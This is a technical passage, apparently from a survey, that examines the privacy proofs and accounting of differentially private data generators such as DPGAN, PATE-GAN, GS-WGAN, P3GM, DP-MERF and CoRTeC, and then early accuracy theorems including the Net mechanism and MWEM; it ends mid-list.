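The central-limit formula is an approximation that becomes exact only in the limit of many steps with a small sampling rate, so the ε it gives for a real training run can be too low. A Rényi accountant gives a proved upper bound by adding up the Rényi divergence of the steps at a chosen order. In the 10,000-step example, each step adds about 0.00036 at order 4, so the whole run adds 3.6. Converting this total to an ε at δ = 0.00001 adds 3.1, so ε is about 6.7. *Private GANs, Revisited* recommends a newer numerical method that gives tighter bounds than the Rényi accountant.

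These calculations assume that the program samples each record independently at every step. They do not cover the many training programs that instead shuffle the data and work through it in fixed batches.

### DPGAN and DPWGAN

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2018) proposed DPGAN, one of the first private GANs. It builds on the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose discriminator estimates the distance between the real and generated distributions. A WGAN needs a discriminator whose score changes only gradually as the input row changes, so the program clips every weight to a fixed range, from −c to c, after each step.

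DPGAN relies on these limits on the weights and does not clip gradients. Xie and colleagues prove that if the weights and the data are bounded, and the network's activation function also has a bounded range and slope, then no record's gradient can be longer than

2c · B · S² · Σ m_k m_(k+1)

where B and S are the limits on the activation function and its slope, and m_k is the number of nodes in layer k. The program adds noise in proportion to this bound. Avoiding clipping leaves the true gradients undistorted, but the bound grows with the number of connections in the network. For a single pair of 100-node layers with c = 0.01 and B = S = 1, it is already 200, so a noise multiplier of 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 200 to a sum of gradients that may be far shorter than the bound.

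The way DPGAN's proof counts steps is a more serious problem. Its main lemma chooses the noise multiplier as

σ = 2q · √(n · ln(1/δ)) / ε

where n is the number of discriminator steps between two updates of the generator. Xie and colleagues state that this covers the records used in one such round. They then claim (ε, δ)-DP for the finished generator by post-processing. But every new round goes back to the real records, so post-processing does not cover it.

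In the DPGAN experiment on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, training ran for 500,000 rounds of five discriminator steps each, or 2.5 million steps in total. With the experiment's batch size of 64, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.016 for the five steps in one round and about 11 for all 2.5 million steps. The theorem behind the formula requires a multiplier of at least 1, so it does not cover the lower value. Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020) say in *DP-CGAN* that it is unclear how DPGAN accounts for its overall budget. DPGAN's design can still support a valid guarantee if the program counts every step.

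*RDP-GAN* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds up the privacy loss over all iterations, but it adds noise to the value of the discriminator's loss, the number that training optimizes, instead of to its gradients. Noise added to a loss normally disappears when the program computes gradients, because it does not depend on the weights. Ma and colleagues instead carry the noise backwards through the network as part of the last layer's error. The gradient for a weight is that error multiplied by the input to its layer, which is computed from the real record without added noise. It is therefore doubtful that their argument shows the discriminator is private.

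The name DPWGAN is used for more than one method or program. *Differentially Private GANs for Generating Synthetic Indoor Location Data* (2024) uses it for a method that has the same update equations as DPGAN, so it limits the weights and does not clip gradients. Annamalai and colleagues use it for two programs, one entered in the NIST contest and one in the Synthcity software library, and their audits found privacy violations in both. An organisation that reports using DPWGAN should therefore say which program it ran and how that program counted its steps.

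### Labels and tables: DP-CGAN and DP-CTGAN

DP-CGAN generates labels along with the records, such as a digit's name with its image, so that recipients can train a classifier. The discriminator learns from both real and generated rows. Earlier methods clipped the gradient of the combined loss, so a large gradient from a generated row could take up most of the permitted length. DP-CGAN clips the real and generated gradients separately, then sums them and adds noise, which gives the designer better control over the sensitivity to real records.

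Torkzadehmahani and colleagues use a Rényi accountant to add up the privacy loss from every discriminator step, and they stop training when the total reaches the privacy budget. Their MNIST experiment used batches of 600 images, which gives a sampling rate of 0.01, as in the worked example above.

DP-CTGAN applies DP-SGD to CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023) explains that ordinary GANs have difficulty with columns that contain categories or mix categories with numbers. CTGAN normalises each numerical column according to the clusters in its values, and its generator can produce rows with a requested category. It also uses training-by-sampling, which samples rare categories more often than they occur in the data. According to *Learning Tunable and Auditable Specifications for Private Tabular Data* (2026), DP-CTGAN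 clips each record's gradient and adds noise, which gives it a formal (ε, δ) guarantee.

Several features of CTGAN can invalidate that guarantee if the program doesn't account for them. Finding the clusters in a column uses the real data, so it needs its own share of the privacy budget. Training-by-sampling conflicts with the assumption that every record has the same small chance of entering a batch. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, which are also the patients an attacker could most easily single out, and the program draws one of them a fifth of the time. In batches of 100, each of the ten then appears about twice per batch instead of once in 100 batches, which is 200 times as often as under uniform sampling.

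*DP-TBART* (2023) makes similar objections to CTAB-GAN+, a later GAN for tables that also claims DP. The CTAB-GAN+ paper has no complete proof. The method fits its clusters without noise, and its budget calculation does not change when it samples rare rows more often. It also takes training steps on an extra loss computed directly from real records. *DP-TBART* concludes that there is reason to believe CTAB-GAN+ does not satisfy DP.

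### GS-WGAN moves the noise

*GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) trains the discriminator without noise and protects the information that passes from it to the generator, because an organisation releases only the generator.

That information is a gradient with respect to a generated row, which shows how to change the row's values to raise its discriminator score. The program clips this gradient to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise. It then calculates, without using real data, how to change the generator's weights to move the row in the direction of the noisy gradient. This gradient has one number per value in the row, such as 784 for an MNIST image, instead of one for each of the discriminator's many weights.

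Clipping also does less damage in GS-WGAN than in DP-SGD. Chen and colleagues observed gradient lengths of about 12 ± 10 with a standard GAN loss, while typical clipping limits are much lower, for example 4. GS-WGAN adds a penalty that trains the discriminator to keep the length of its gradients with respect to its input close to 1, so a limit of 1 removes little information and needs no tuning.

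In the proof, one patient's record may have changed the discriminator in any way. The gradient for a generated row could then point in the opposite direction, which for two vectors of length 1 is a difference of 2. The Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity 2 has a Rényi divergence of 2λ/σ² at order λ. If the generator learns from B rows in one step, the bound for the step is

2Bλ/σ²

A DP-SGD step adds λ/(2σ²) to the privacy loss before sampling is taken into account. With the same noise multiplier and 32 generated rows, a GS-WGAN step adds 128 times as much. To offset this, GS-WGAN splits the data among many discriminators and uses a random one at each step. In the experiments, giving each discriminator 1/1000 of the data worked well, which on MNIST means 60 images each. *DTGAN* (2021) argues that with so many discriminators, each gets too few training steps to keep up with the generator.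 Chen and colleagues address this by first training the discriminators against a separate, unreleased generator. This uses no privacy budget because the proof holds for any discriminator.

The guarantee does not cover the discriminators. An organisation that published them, or lost them in a breach, would expose networks that were each trained without noise on data from a few dozen people. With DP-SGD, the same guarantee covers both the generator and the discriminator.

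DP-CGAN passes the labels of real records to the generator, and Chen and colleagues note that this requires assuming the labels are not private. In the hospital's case, the label might be the diagnosis. GS-WGAN doesn't need this assumption because it draws labels from a uniform distribution that doesn't depend on the data.

A proof may still offer little protection if ε is large. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained GS-WGAN on handwriting images divided among many users' devices, with a guarantee of ε = 599. They report that a competing method's ε was about 10,000 times larger, but neither value puts a practical limit on what an attacker could learn.

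### How PATE-GAN uses votes

In PATE, an organisation splits its records into separate groups and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on labels for public records, and the organisation adds noise to the vote counts. It then trains a student model on the public records and their noisy labels, and releases only the student.

A hospital may have no public records to label. PATE-GAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses rows from its own generator instead. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes a training loop that runs until the privacy budget runs out.

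1. Each teacher is a discriminator that learns to tell the real records in its own group from generated rows.
2. The generator makes new rows, and each teacher votes on whether they are real. The program adds Laplace noise to the two vote counts and gives each row the label with the higher noisy count.
3. The student, another discriminator, trains on the generated rows and their noisy labels.
4. The generator trains against the student.

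The privacy argument requires that the groups share no records. One patient's record can then influence only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each row. If that vote switches, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, a total change of 2. With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ, each label therefore satisfies 2γ-DP. The student learns only from generated rows and noisy labels, and the generator learns only from the student, so by post-processing both have the same guarantee as the full set of labels. The teachers have no such guarantee and must not be released.

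PATE-GAN's accountant charges less when the teachers agree, because one changed vote is then unlikely to affect the result. It first bounds the probability that the noise reverses the majority by

p = (2 + γd) / (4e^(γd))

where d is the difference between the two vote counts. With 100 teachers and a γ of 0.1, a vote of 90 to 10 gives a p of about 0.0008 and adds 0.007 to the accountant's total at order 10. A vote of 55 to 45 gives a p of 0.28 and adds 1.3. An accountant that ignored the votes would have to charge 2.2 for every label.

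More teachers make large majorities possible, but each teacher has fewer records to learn from. The student also receives little information from each vote, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a continuous measurement, as Chen, Gong and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*.

### Where PATE-GAN's analysis departs from PATE's

In an appendix to their paper, Ganev and colleagues compare PATE-GAN's privacy analysis with the original analysis of PATE and find several discrepancies.

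The most important inconsistency concerns the amount of noise. The PATE-GAN paper defines a mechanism that adds Laplace noise of scale λ and states that it satisfies (1/λ)-DP. In PATE, noise of scale 1/γ gives 2γ-DP, so the PATE-GAN guarantee should be (2/λ)-DP. PATE-GAN's accountant includes the factor of 2 but substitutes λ for γ, which treats the noise as having scale 1/λ. A programmer who followed the paper's definition with λ = 0.1 would add noise of scale 0.1, so each label would satisfy only 20-DP. The accountant would report 0.2-DP, which requires noise of scale 10. The two readings agree only when λ is 1. The original researchers' code is also inconsistent, since one version adds noise of scale λ and another adds noise of scale 1/λ.

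PATE-GAN also omits a condition on p. The formula that gives a smaller bound on privacy loss when teachers agree is proved only for p below (e^(2γ) − 1)/(e^(4γ) − 1), which simplifies to 1/(e^(2γ) + 1). This limit is always below one half, and a tied vote gives a p of exactly one half. The accountant can therefore apply the formula to close votes, where it is unproved.

Another omission does not weaken privacy. PATE's code uses the smallest of three upper bounds on the privacy loss, while PATE-GAN uses only two of them. Leaving out a valid bound can make the estimated loss too high but never too low, so it can only waste some of the privacy budget.

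The final ε is a problem because it depends on the votes, and so on the real records. The original PATE analysis requires adding noise to ε before it is published, but PATE-GAN reports the exact value. Its training also stops when this value reaches the target, so the length of training depends on the real records too.

Ganev and colleagues leave these discrepancies for future work. The discrepancies do not affect the basic argument that each patient can change only one vote per row, so a corrected accountant could support a valid guarantee, but the published analysis does not yet support one. All six public implementations they examined also leak more than they should, partly because of coding errors.

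### GANs that rely on resisting known attacks

*Synthcity* (2023), which describes the software library of that name, divides private generators into those that use DP and those designed to withstand specific attacks. It warns that data from the second group remain open to attacks the designers did not consider or nobody has yet invented.

ADS-GAN, published in 2020 by Yoon and van der Schaar with Lydia Drumright, is one such method. It penalises the generator for producing rows too close to real ones. It counts a patient as identifiable if some synthetic row is closer to that patient's record than any other real record is, and it tries to keep the share of identifiable patients below a chosen limit. This limit is called epsilon but is unrelated to the ε in DP. An epsilon of 0.1 allows 100 out of 1,000 patients to be identifiable. A distance rule can also reveal where the real records are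 through gaps in the synthetic data, a weakness that Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues described in their Turing Institute report.

privGAN, from Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, aims to prevent memorisation. It splits the data into N parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator, sees a generated row and guesses which generator made it. Each generator tries to fool both its own discriminator and the privacy discriminator, with a weight that sets the balance between realism and privacy. A generator that copied records from its own part would be easy to recognise, so this encourages all the generators to learn what the parts have in common.

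Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this training is equivalent to fitting each generator to its own part of the data while limiting how far the generators' distributions can differ. That result does not limit the effect of any one record, and they leave privacy guarantees to future work. It also does not cover a patient whose records appear in several parts. If a patient's ten hospital visits were spread across the parts, every generator could memorise the patient and the privacy discriminator could not tell the generators apart.

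privGAN was tested on four image datasets. One attack ranked images by the discriminator's score, and another checked whether the generated images lay closer to a set of training images than to a set of other images. A further calculation gave the best result that any attack could achieve from the discriminator's scores alone. This limit does not apply to attackers who also study the generated images or the generator's weights.

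*HydraGAN* (DeSmet and Cook, 2021) protects a sensitive column instead of membership. One of its networks learns from real records to predict that column from the others, and the generator learns to produce rows on which the prediction is wrong. The loss is lowest when the error is exactly 0.25, so an attacker who knows the design could try to correct for it. HydraGAN also works against the aims of many data users. If the sensitive column is diagnosis, the method is designed to weaken the link between smoking and disease, which DP would allow a release to keep. The paper includes a formal proof about whether the competing networks reach an equilibrium, but this proof gives no privacy guarantee.

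The main argument for these methods is that they preserve more utility. Mukherjee and colleagues say that DPGAN and similar methods produce much poorer images than ordinary GANs, whereas classifiers trained on privGAN's images lost almost no accuracy. DeSmet and Cook argue that noise may harm models that depend on good data, and that a generator that keeps learning to resist an attacker may protect people better than a fixed amount of noise. Jordon and colleagues, who developed PATE-GAN, concede that both it and DPGAN lose a lot of utility at a meaningful level of privacy.

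Some proofs guarantee little privacy. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz compared methods at an ε of 10, a common choice in earlier work on private GANs. If the noise behaves like a single Gaussian mechanism, an ε of 10 at a δ of 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 2. An attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members could then identify up to 64% of members. A faulty implementation of a method with a proof may also be less private than a method without one. Ganev and colleagues cite an attack in which one version of PATE-GAN was less private than ADS-GAN, which has no proof.

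Still, the 64% limit covers every attacker and every patient, whereas an attack's average results can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose half the people tested are members, and an attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty but guesses at random about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 50.25%, barely better than chance. If the model was trained on a hospital's 10,000 patients, the attack would still expose 100 of them. Theorems covered later show that even samples from an ordinary GAN have a weak DP guarantee, but it is far weaker than the protection these methods aim to provide.

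### How many GANs have a proof

Nobody appears to have published a count of GAN methods with and without a DP proof. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a systematic survey, describes at least six private GANs: DPGAN, four others based on WGAN, and one based on PATE. In 2026, Chen, Gong and Wang listed five for tabular data, four that use noisy gradients and one that uses noisy votes. Both lists include only methods designed for DP, so they can't be used to calculate what share of all GANs such methods make up.

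*A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (Ghosheh, Li and Zhu, 2022) covers a wider range of GANs, from literature published up to January 2022. It sorts them into five groups by purpose: protecting privacy, generating different kinds of records, adding training data, filling in missing values and estimating treatment effects. Many GANs for health records therefore had main goals other than privacy. Xie and colleagues, for example, warn that medGAN, an early and influential one, does not guarantee protection for sensitive information.

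Any count of GANs with proven privacy also depends on what qualifies as a proof. DPGAN has a published theorem, but its privacy budget calculation covers only one round of training. PATE-GAN's basic argument is sound, but its privacy accounting contains errors. CTAB-GAN+ claims differential privacy without a complete proof. A reviewer who accepted each paper's claim would count all three as private, but one who checked the accounting would count none without corrections.

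## What is proved for variational autoencoders and the generators that followed

The privacy proof is simpler for a VAE than for a GAN because there is no adversarial network. Training minimizes a single loss, and each real record has its own gradient, as DP-SGD requires. *Differentially Private Data Generative Models* proposed a private VAE, DP-VaeGM, and a private generator based on a plain autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's penalty that keeps encodings close to a normal distribution.

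### Releasing the decoder

If the program trains the whole network with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers both the encoder and the decoder. The hospital needs to release only the decoder, which is enough to generate records. Withholding the encoder gives an attacker less to study but does not lower the proved ε.

Adding noise to the decoder's gradients alone is enough only if the encoder does not depend on the private records or was itself trained with DP. This is true even if the encoder never leaves the hospital. A GAN's generator needs no noise of its own because it never receives a real record, but both the encoder and the decoder of a VAE do. If the encoder trains without noise, one patient's record can change the encoder, and with it the codes of all the other patients. In a batch of 100, each of the other 99 gradients could then change by up to 2C, where C is the clipping limit. Including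 the patient's own gradient, the sum could move by 199C, while the noise is designed to hide a change of C.

### Giving the network less to learn

Ordinary VAEs trained with DP-SGD perform poorly. Takagi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) found in *P3GM* that one produced very noisy images of handwritten digits at ε = 1. Several methods try to simplify what the network must learn.

In *Differentially Private Mixture of Generative Neural Networks*, Acs, Melis and colleagues (2017) train a separate network for each group of similar records. They form the groups with a private version of k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each record to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its records. In each of 20 rounds, their program adds Gaussian noise to the cluster sizes and to the sums from which it computes the averages. It then uses DP-SGD to train each cluster's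 network, which is either a VAE or an older model called a restricted Boltzmann machine.

Each training step uses a batch from one cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size. A record has the same chance of entering a step as it would with a single network, so ten networks use no more privacy budget than one trained for the same total number of steps. On the MNIST digits, clustering and 20 passes through the data gave an ε of 1.74. Ten VAEs produced clearer images than one. But when Takagi and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1, a classifier trained on its images was only 50% accurate. The images were clear but too similar, because they stayed close to the cluster centres.

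The privacy analysis has two weaknesses. First, Acs and colleagues give the privacy loss of Gaussian noise as (λ² + λ)/(4σ²), where λ is the order of the calculation, but their derivation leads to twice that. The stated loss for the clustering is therefore too low under the replace-one definition that their proof uses, though it is correct under add/remove, where one record affects one cluster instead of two. Second, the program decides which network generates each row using the exact cluster sizes from the real records. A valid release would need noisy sizes.

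The method takes its starting centres from public records that resemble the private ones. The guarantee does not cover the people in those public records, and a hospital may have no such records to use.

DP-SYN groups records by a label, such as the diagnosis, and trains a private autoencoder on each group, as Tantipongpipat, Waites and colleagues (2019) explain in *Differentially Private Synthetic Mixed-Type Data Generation For Unsupervised Learning*. A plain autoencoder's codes need not follow a bell curve, so DP-SYN also fits a mixture of bell curves to the codes to learn which ones are plausible. This fit needs its own noise, because a real record's code is still private information even if the encoder is private. In a test on Adult, an extract of US census records that is a common benchmark, DP-SYN generated only people of the majority race, who make up 85.5% of the real records.

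### P3GM fits part of the model first

P3GM fixes part of the encoder before the main training starts.

1. The program adds Gaussian noise to the covariance matrix of the data and finds the directions in which the records vary most, usually ten. A record's position along these directions becomes the centre of its code and does not change again.
2. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to these positions, with noise in each of 20 rounds.
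3. It uses DP-SGD to train the decoder and the part of the encoder that sets the spread of each code.

To make a record, the recipient draws a code from the mixture and decodes it, so the hospital releases the mixture along with the decoder. The proof adds up the Rényi divergences of the three steps at some order α and converts the total to ε:

ε = r₁(α) + 20 · r₂(α) + T · r₃(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

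where r₁ is the loss from the first step, r₂ and r₃ are the losses from one round of the second and third steps, and T is the number of DP-SGD steps.

The network has less left to learn, so it needs fewer noisy steps. But P3GM cannot reach some solutions that an ordinary VAE could. Takagi and colleagues found that P3GM's reconstruction error fell steadily during training, while that of the ordinary private VAE fluctuated. At ε = 1, a classifier trained on P3GM's digits was right 79% of the time, compared with 86% for a classifier trained on digits from a VAE without privacy.

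A proof that combines several steps fails if any one of them is not private. The first published version of P3GM used the Wishart mechanism for step 1, which other researchers later showed does not satisfy DP. Takagi and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise and report that P3GM still did better than its competitors. The proof still has a smaller gap, because the algorithm takes the mean of the data as an input but the formula has no term for it. The mean must therefore come from public knowledge or have its own share of the privacy budget.

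### Are VAEs easier to train privately than GANs?

Takagi and colleagues argue that GANs are poorly suited to DP because they need many training steps and often produce only a few kinds of record, a failure called mode collapse. They point out that DPGAN needed a separate model for each digit.

On MNIST, P3GM's settings imply about 840 DP-SGD steps and those of Acs and colleagues about 12,000, while DPGAN took 2.5 million. With P3GM's sampling rate and noise multiplier, the central-limit formula gives a μ of about 0.11 for 840 steps and about 6 for 2.5 million.

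DPGAN is an extreme case, however, and the P3GM experiments did not include a GAN. Tantipongpipat and colleagues compared GANs with VAEs using a hybrid called DP-auto-GAN. It first trains an autoencoder with DP-SGD, then trains a GAN whose generator produces short codes that the decoder turns into rows. The program adds noise when it trains the encoder, decoder and discriminator, and the hospital releases only the generator and decoder. On Adult, at ε values from 0.36 to 1.01, DP-auto-GAN's data matched the real relationships between columns more closely than a private VAE's did. An ordinary private GAN did well at 1.01 but deteriorated quickly at lower values. GANs can therefore compete with VAEs when they have fewer dimensions to learn.

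DP-auto-GAN also shows why the order of the privacy calculation matters. Suppose the autoencoder and the GAN each use a ρ of 0.02. If the hospital converts each ρ to an ε at half the total δ of 0.00001 and then adds the two, it gets a total ε of 2.02. If it adds the ρ values first and converts once, it gets 1.40 for the same training. Tantipongpipat and colleagues found a similar reduction, about 30%, in their runs.

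### Adding noise once

DP-SGD uses some of the privacy budget at every step. A program can instead compute a summary of the records, add noise to it, and train a generator until its rows match the noisy summary. Because the training uses only the noisy summary, by post-processing the hospital can run it for any number of steps, or restart it with different settings, without increasing ε.

DP-MERF's summary is a list of averages called random Fourier features. In a common version, the program picks random directions, computes the sine and cosine of each record's position along every direction, and averages the results over all records. It adds Gaussian noise to these averages once, then trains the generator G to minimise

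‖m − (1/B) Σ φ(G(z))‖²

where m is the list of noisy averages, φ gives the features of one row, and the sum runs over B generated rows, each made from random numbers z.

The features are scaled so that each record's list of features has Euclidean length 1. Replacing one of n records then moves the list of averages by a distance of at most 2/n. With 10,000 patients, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the noise on each average has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Across 1,000 averages, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.03, while the list of averages has a length of at most 1.

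The generator can learn only what the summary contains. In the paper that introduces the MargNet generator, Chen and colleagues point out that Fourier features would need infinitely many dimensions to capture a distribution exactly. With a finite list, two different tables can have the same averages, and training does not favour the right one. A longer list distinguishes more tables but also carries more noise. With 100,000 averages, the total length of the noise in the example rises to about 0.3.

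GEM trains a neural network to match noisy answers to marginal queries, such as the number of smokers in their sixties. In each round, it picks a query that the current generator answers badly, measures the true answer with noise, and retrains the generator on all the noisy answers so far. Each round uses some of the privacy budget, but the many training steps within a round use none.

Chen and colleagues criticise GEM for using part of the privacy budget on each query separately. A patient falls into only one cell of a marginal, so a program can measure all 20 cells of a table with the same ρ and the same noise per cell as for a single cell. If it instead divides that ρ among 20 separate queries, the noise in each cell is about 4.5 times as large. GEM also doesn't directly measure any combination of columns that no selected query covers.

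### Diffusion models and fine-tuned language models

Methods that select and measure marginals still dominate for tables, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. For images and text, organisations more often use large neural networks pretrained on public data.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a real image and the network learns to predict what was added. This added noise does not make the model private, because the network still learns from the clean image. The privacy comes from DP-SGD, which Ponomareva and colleagues describe as the workhorse for private images, with both GANs and diffusion models.

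When training a diffusion model with DP-SGD, the program can make several copies of an image with different amounts of noise and average their gradients before clipping. This makes the training signal steadier without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the image still contributes only one clipped gradient.

DP fine-tuning takes a model pretrained on public text or images and continues training it on the private records with DP-SGD. Pretraining already covers general patterns such as grammar or the look of a photograph, which leaves less to learn from noisy gradients. Some programs update only a small set of added weights, which reduces the total noise. Ponomareva and colleagues say DP fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when there are enough private data and computing power. The guarantee covers the fine-tuned weights as well as the generated text. However, if the program clips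 the gradient of each document, the stated ε protects a single document rather than everything a person has written.

Researchers have also fine-tuned language models on tables by writing each row as text. *CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) describes two methods, DP-LLMTGen and DP-2Stage, that first train the model on made-up rows so that it learns the format without using private data. DP-2Stage can draw the made-up values from the ranges in the private table, and a full privacy guarantee would have to account for those ranges.

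The results on tables are weaker than those on text. Nnona measured how far the distributions of column pairs in synthetic Adult data were from those in the real data at ε = 2, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. With 1,000 rows, AIM had an error of 0.07, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by the DP-LLMTGen procedure had 0.17, and DP-2Stage had 0.45. Nnona warns that the test understates how well DP-LLMTGen performs.

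### Private Evolution

Private Evolution gets useful data from a public model without training the model. The first version was for images, and a later one handles text.

1. The public model generates a set of candidates.
2. Each private record votes for the candidate most similar to it.
3. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and keeps candidates with high noisy counts.
4. The public model produces variations of these candidates, and the process repeats.

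Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1 in each round. With a noise standard deviation of 10, each round has ρ = 1/200, so ten rounds have ρ = 0.05, or ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 0.00001. The privacy budget does not depend on the size of the model, which may have billions of weights.

The noise matters most when there are few votes per candidate. If 10,000 records vote on 1,000 candidates, each candidate gets ten votes on average, about as many as the noise adds or removes. With only 100 candidates, the average is 100 votes and the popular candidates stand out.

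In Private Evolution, the company that runs the public model receives only the selected candidates, which the guarantee covers, and no private records. With DP fine-tuning, the private records must reach the computers that train the model. But Private Evolution can only select and vary what the public model can produce, so it may do badly on data unlike anything public. Nnona reports that an adaptation for tables did no better than simple baselines on New York taxi data. Another version, Tab-PE, replaces the public model with simple random changes to the rows.

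### CoRTeC publishes the summary

In most methods that add noise once, the summary is an intermediate step. CoRTeC, which Nnona published in November 2026, releases the summary itself as a file of noisy counts. Anyone can turn the counts into rows with any generator they prefer.

The program first divides people into groups called cohorts. The counts suit data whose users want to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. For Adult, a public rule forms 12 cohorts from education and weekly working hours. At ε = 2, the program divides the budget as follows:

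| Released for each cohort | Share of ε | Scale of the Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.04 | 25 |
| Number of people with each outcome, and a histogram of each of 14 columns | 1.568, or about 0.105 for each of 15 measurements | 9.6 |
| Outcome rates in smaller groups, at two levels of detail | 0.392, or 0.196 for each level | 10.2 |

Each person belongs to only one cohort, so all 12 cohorts can use the same privacy budget. For the same reason, the program can publish separate histograms for high and low earners without using more of the budget. The three shares of the budget add up to 2, so the file satisfies 2-DP with δ = 0 under the add/remove definition. Every later step is post-processing and does not weaken this guarantee. A reviewer at the hospital can also read every number before the file is released, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network.

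Nnona tested two ways of producing rows. One fits a maximum-entropy model to the counts with Private-PGM, which MST and AIM also use. The other gives the counts to a language model and prompts it for rows that match them. In both cases, a further step selects the rows that best fit the released counts.

Nnona tested CoRTeC without a language model on Adult at ε = 2, using cohorts that the program chose automatically within the budget. Classifiers trained on the synthetic rows came within 0.02 AUC of those trained on equally many real rows (an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When both decoders used the same public cohorts and the selection step, a 14-billion-parameter language model matched single columns and pairs of columns less closely than the maximum-entropy model did.

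Because CoRTeC fixes its counts in advance, it can miss relationships that AIM would find and measure. AIM matched pairs of columns more closely than CoRTeC in most of the comparisons. Nnona's largest synthetic tables had only 1,000 rows, so the results may not hold for larger tables.

The research code also read the list of categories from the training data, which leaks metadata. One category in Adult, Holand-Netherlands, occurs in only one of 32,561 rows. The public version of the software has the user supply the list.

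### Data that the guarantee leaves out

When a method uses a pretrained model, DP compares two runs that start from the same model and differ in one private record. The guarantee does not cover the use of anyone's data in pretraining. If a patient's record appears in both the hospital's table and the pretraining data, ε limits only the additional disclosure from the hospital's use of the record, and the model may already be able to reproduce it before that use.

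Nnona found a clear case of this. When given only the column names of Adult, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash produced rows of which about 70% were exact copies of the first 25 rows in the public file. This procedure never used the private table, so its ε with respect to that table is zero, yet it output real people's records. The same model copied none of those rows when it worked from CoRTeC's counts.

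The Adult dataset has been public for decades, so these copies harmed nobody. The danger is greater when pretraining data include personal information that someone posted without permission or meant for a small audience. Nnona treats any publicly released model as public information, but notes that other researchers question this assumption.

Memorised data also make it harder to judge how useful a method is. Classifiers trained on rows that Gemini wrote from column names alone scored within 0.025 AUC of those trained on rows from CoRTeC with a language model. On a well-known dataset, a good score may reflect data the model memorised rather than what it learned from the private release. When Nnona replaced the column names and categories with neutral labels, Gemini's rows matched the real data less closely on pairs of columns. Chen and colleagues leave language models out of their comparison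 partly because of memorisation.

A hospital can avoid the problem by training a VAE or diffusion model from scratch on its own records, or by using a method based on noisy counts without a language model. If it uses a pretrained model, it should state which model and which records the ε covers.

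## Theorems on accuracy, and on releasing samples without the model

None of the privacy proofs for these generators shows that the output resembles the real data. *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* (Ullman and Vadhan, 2020) gives the extreme case of an algorithm that always outputs zero, which is perfectly private but useless.

A GAN trained with DP-SGD can fail in much the same way. If the noise is far larger than the gradients, or the privacy budget runs out after a few steps, the generator may produce rows that are little better than random numbers. The (ε, δ) guarantee still holds, because its proof doesn't limit how inaccurate the rows can be.

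An accuracy theorem must specify which statistics it covers, usually a set of counting queries. A counting query computes the fraction of records that meet a condition, such as belonging to a smoker in their sixties. Synthetic data are α-accurate for the set if every query's answer on the synthetic data is within α of its answer on the real data.

### Answering many queries with one table

*A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2013; first published in 2008) proved that one private synthetic table can answer a very large number of counting queries. The result uses an algorithm called the Net mechanism.

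1. For a set C of queries, some small table of about log|C|/α² rows always gives nearly the same answers as the real one. A random sample of the real records would usually do. The size of this small table does not depend on the number of real records.
2. The program lists every possible table of that size, without looking at the real data.
3. It scores each candidate by its largest error on any query, and picks one with the exponential mechanism.

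Replacing one of n records changes any fraction by at most 1/n, so the scores have very low sensitivity. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within

α = c · ((V · log|X| + log(1/β)) / (εn))^(1/3)

where c is a constant and |X| is the number of possible rows. V is the VC-dimension of the queries, the size of the largest group of possible rows that the queries can split in every possible way. It is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of queries, which is why the error grows so slowly as queries are added. The cube root is less welcome, because halving the error takes eight times as many records.

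For example, a table with 20 yes/no columns has 760 two-column queries, such as the fraction of patients who smoke and have diabetes. With the proof's constants and ε = 1, guaranteeing that all 760 answers are within 5 percentage points of the true values requires about 12 million records. Extending the guarantee to all 3.5 billion conditions on any number of columns requires only 3.3 times as many.

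Some dependence on V is unavoidable. Blum and colleagues show that if the table has no more than V/2 records, any ε-DP algorithm must allow errors of at least 1/(2(e^ε + 1)), or 13 percentage points at ε = 1. Otherwise an attacker could use the answers to reconstruct most of the records. They also show that if a column can take any real value, no DP algorithm can guarantee accurate answers to every interval query, such as the share of patients between two ages. They give an efficient algorithm for interval queries when the column has a finite list of possible values.

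The Net mechanism is far too slow to use. In the example with 760 queries, the candidates it must score are small tables of about 10,600 rows, and the number of candidates has more than 60,000 digits.

### MWEM

Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2010), in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, reached a similar bound with a method that people can run in practice. MWEM (multiplicative weights and the exponential mechanism) keeps a weight for every possible row, starts with equal weights and then runs T rounds.

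1. The exponential mechanism, with ε/(2T) of the privacy budget, picks a query that the current weights answer badly.
2. The program counts the real records that meet the query's condition and adds Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε.
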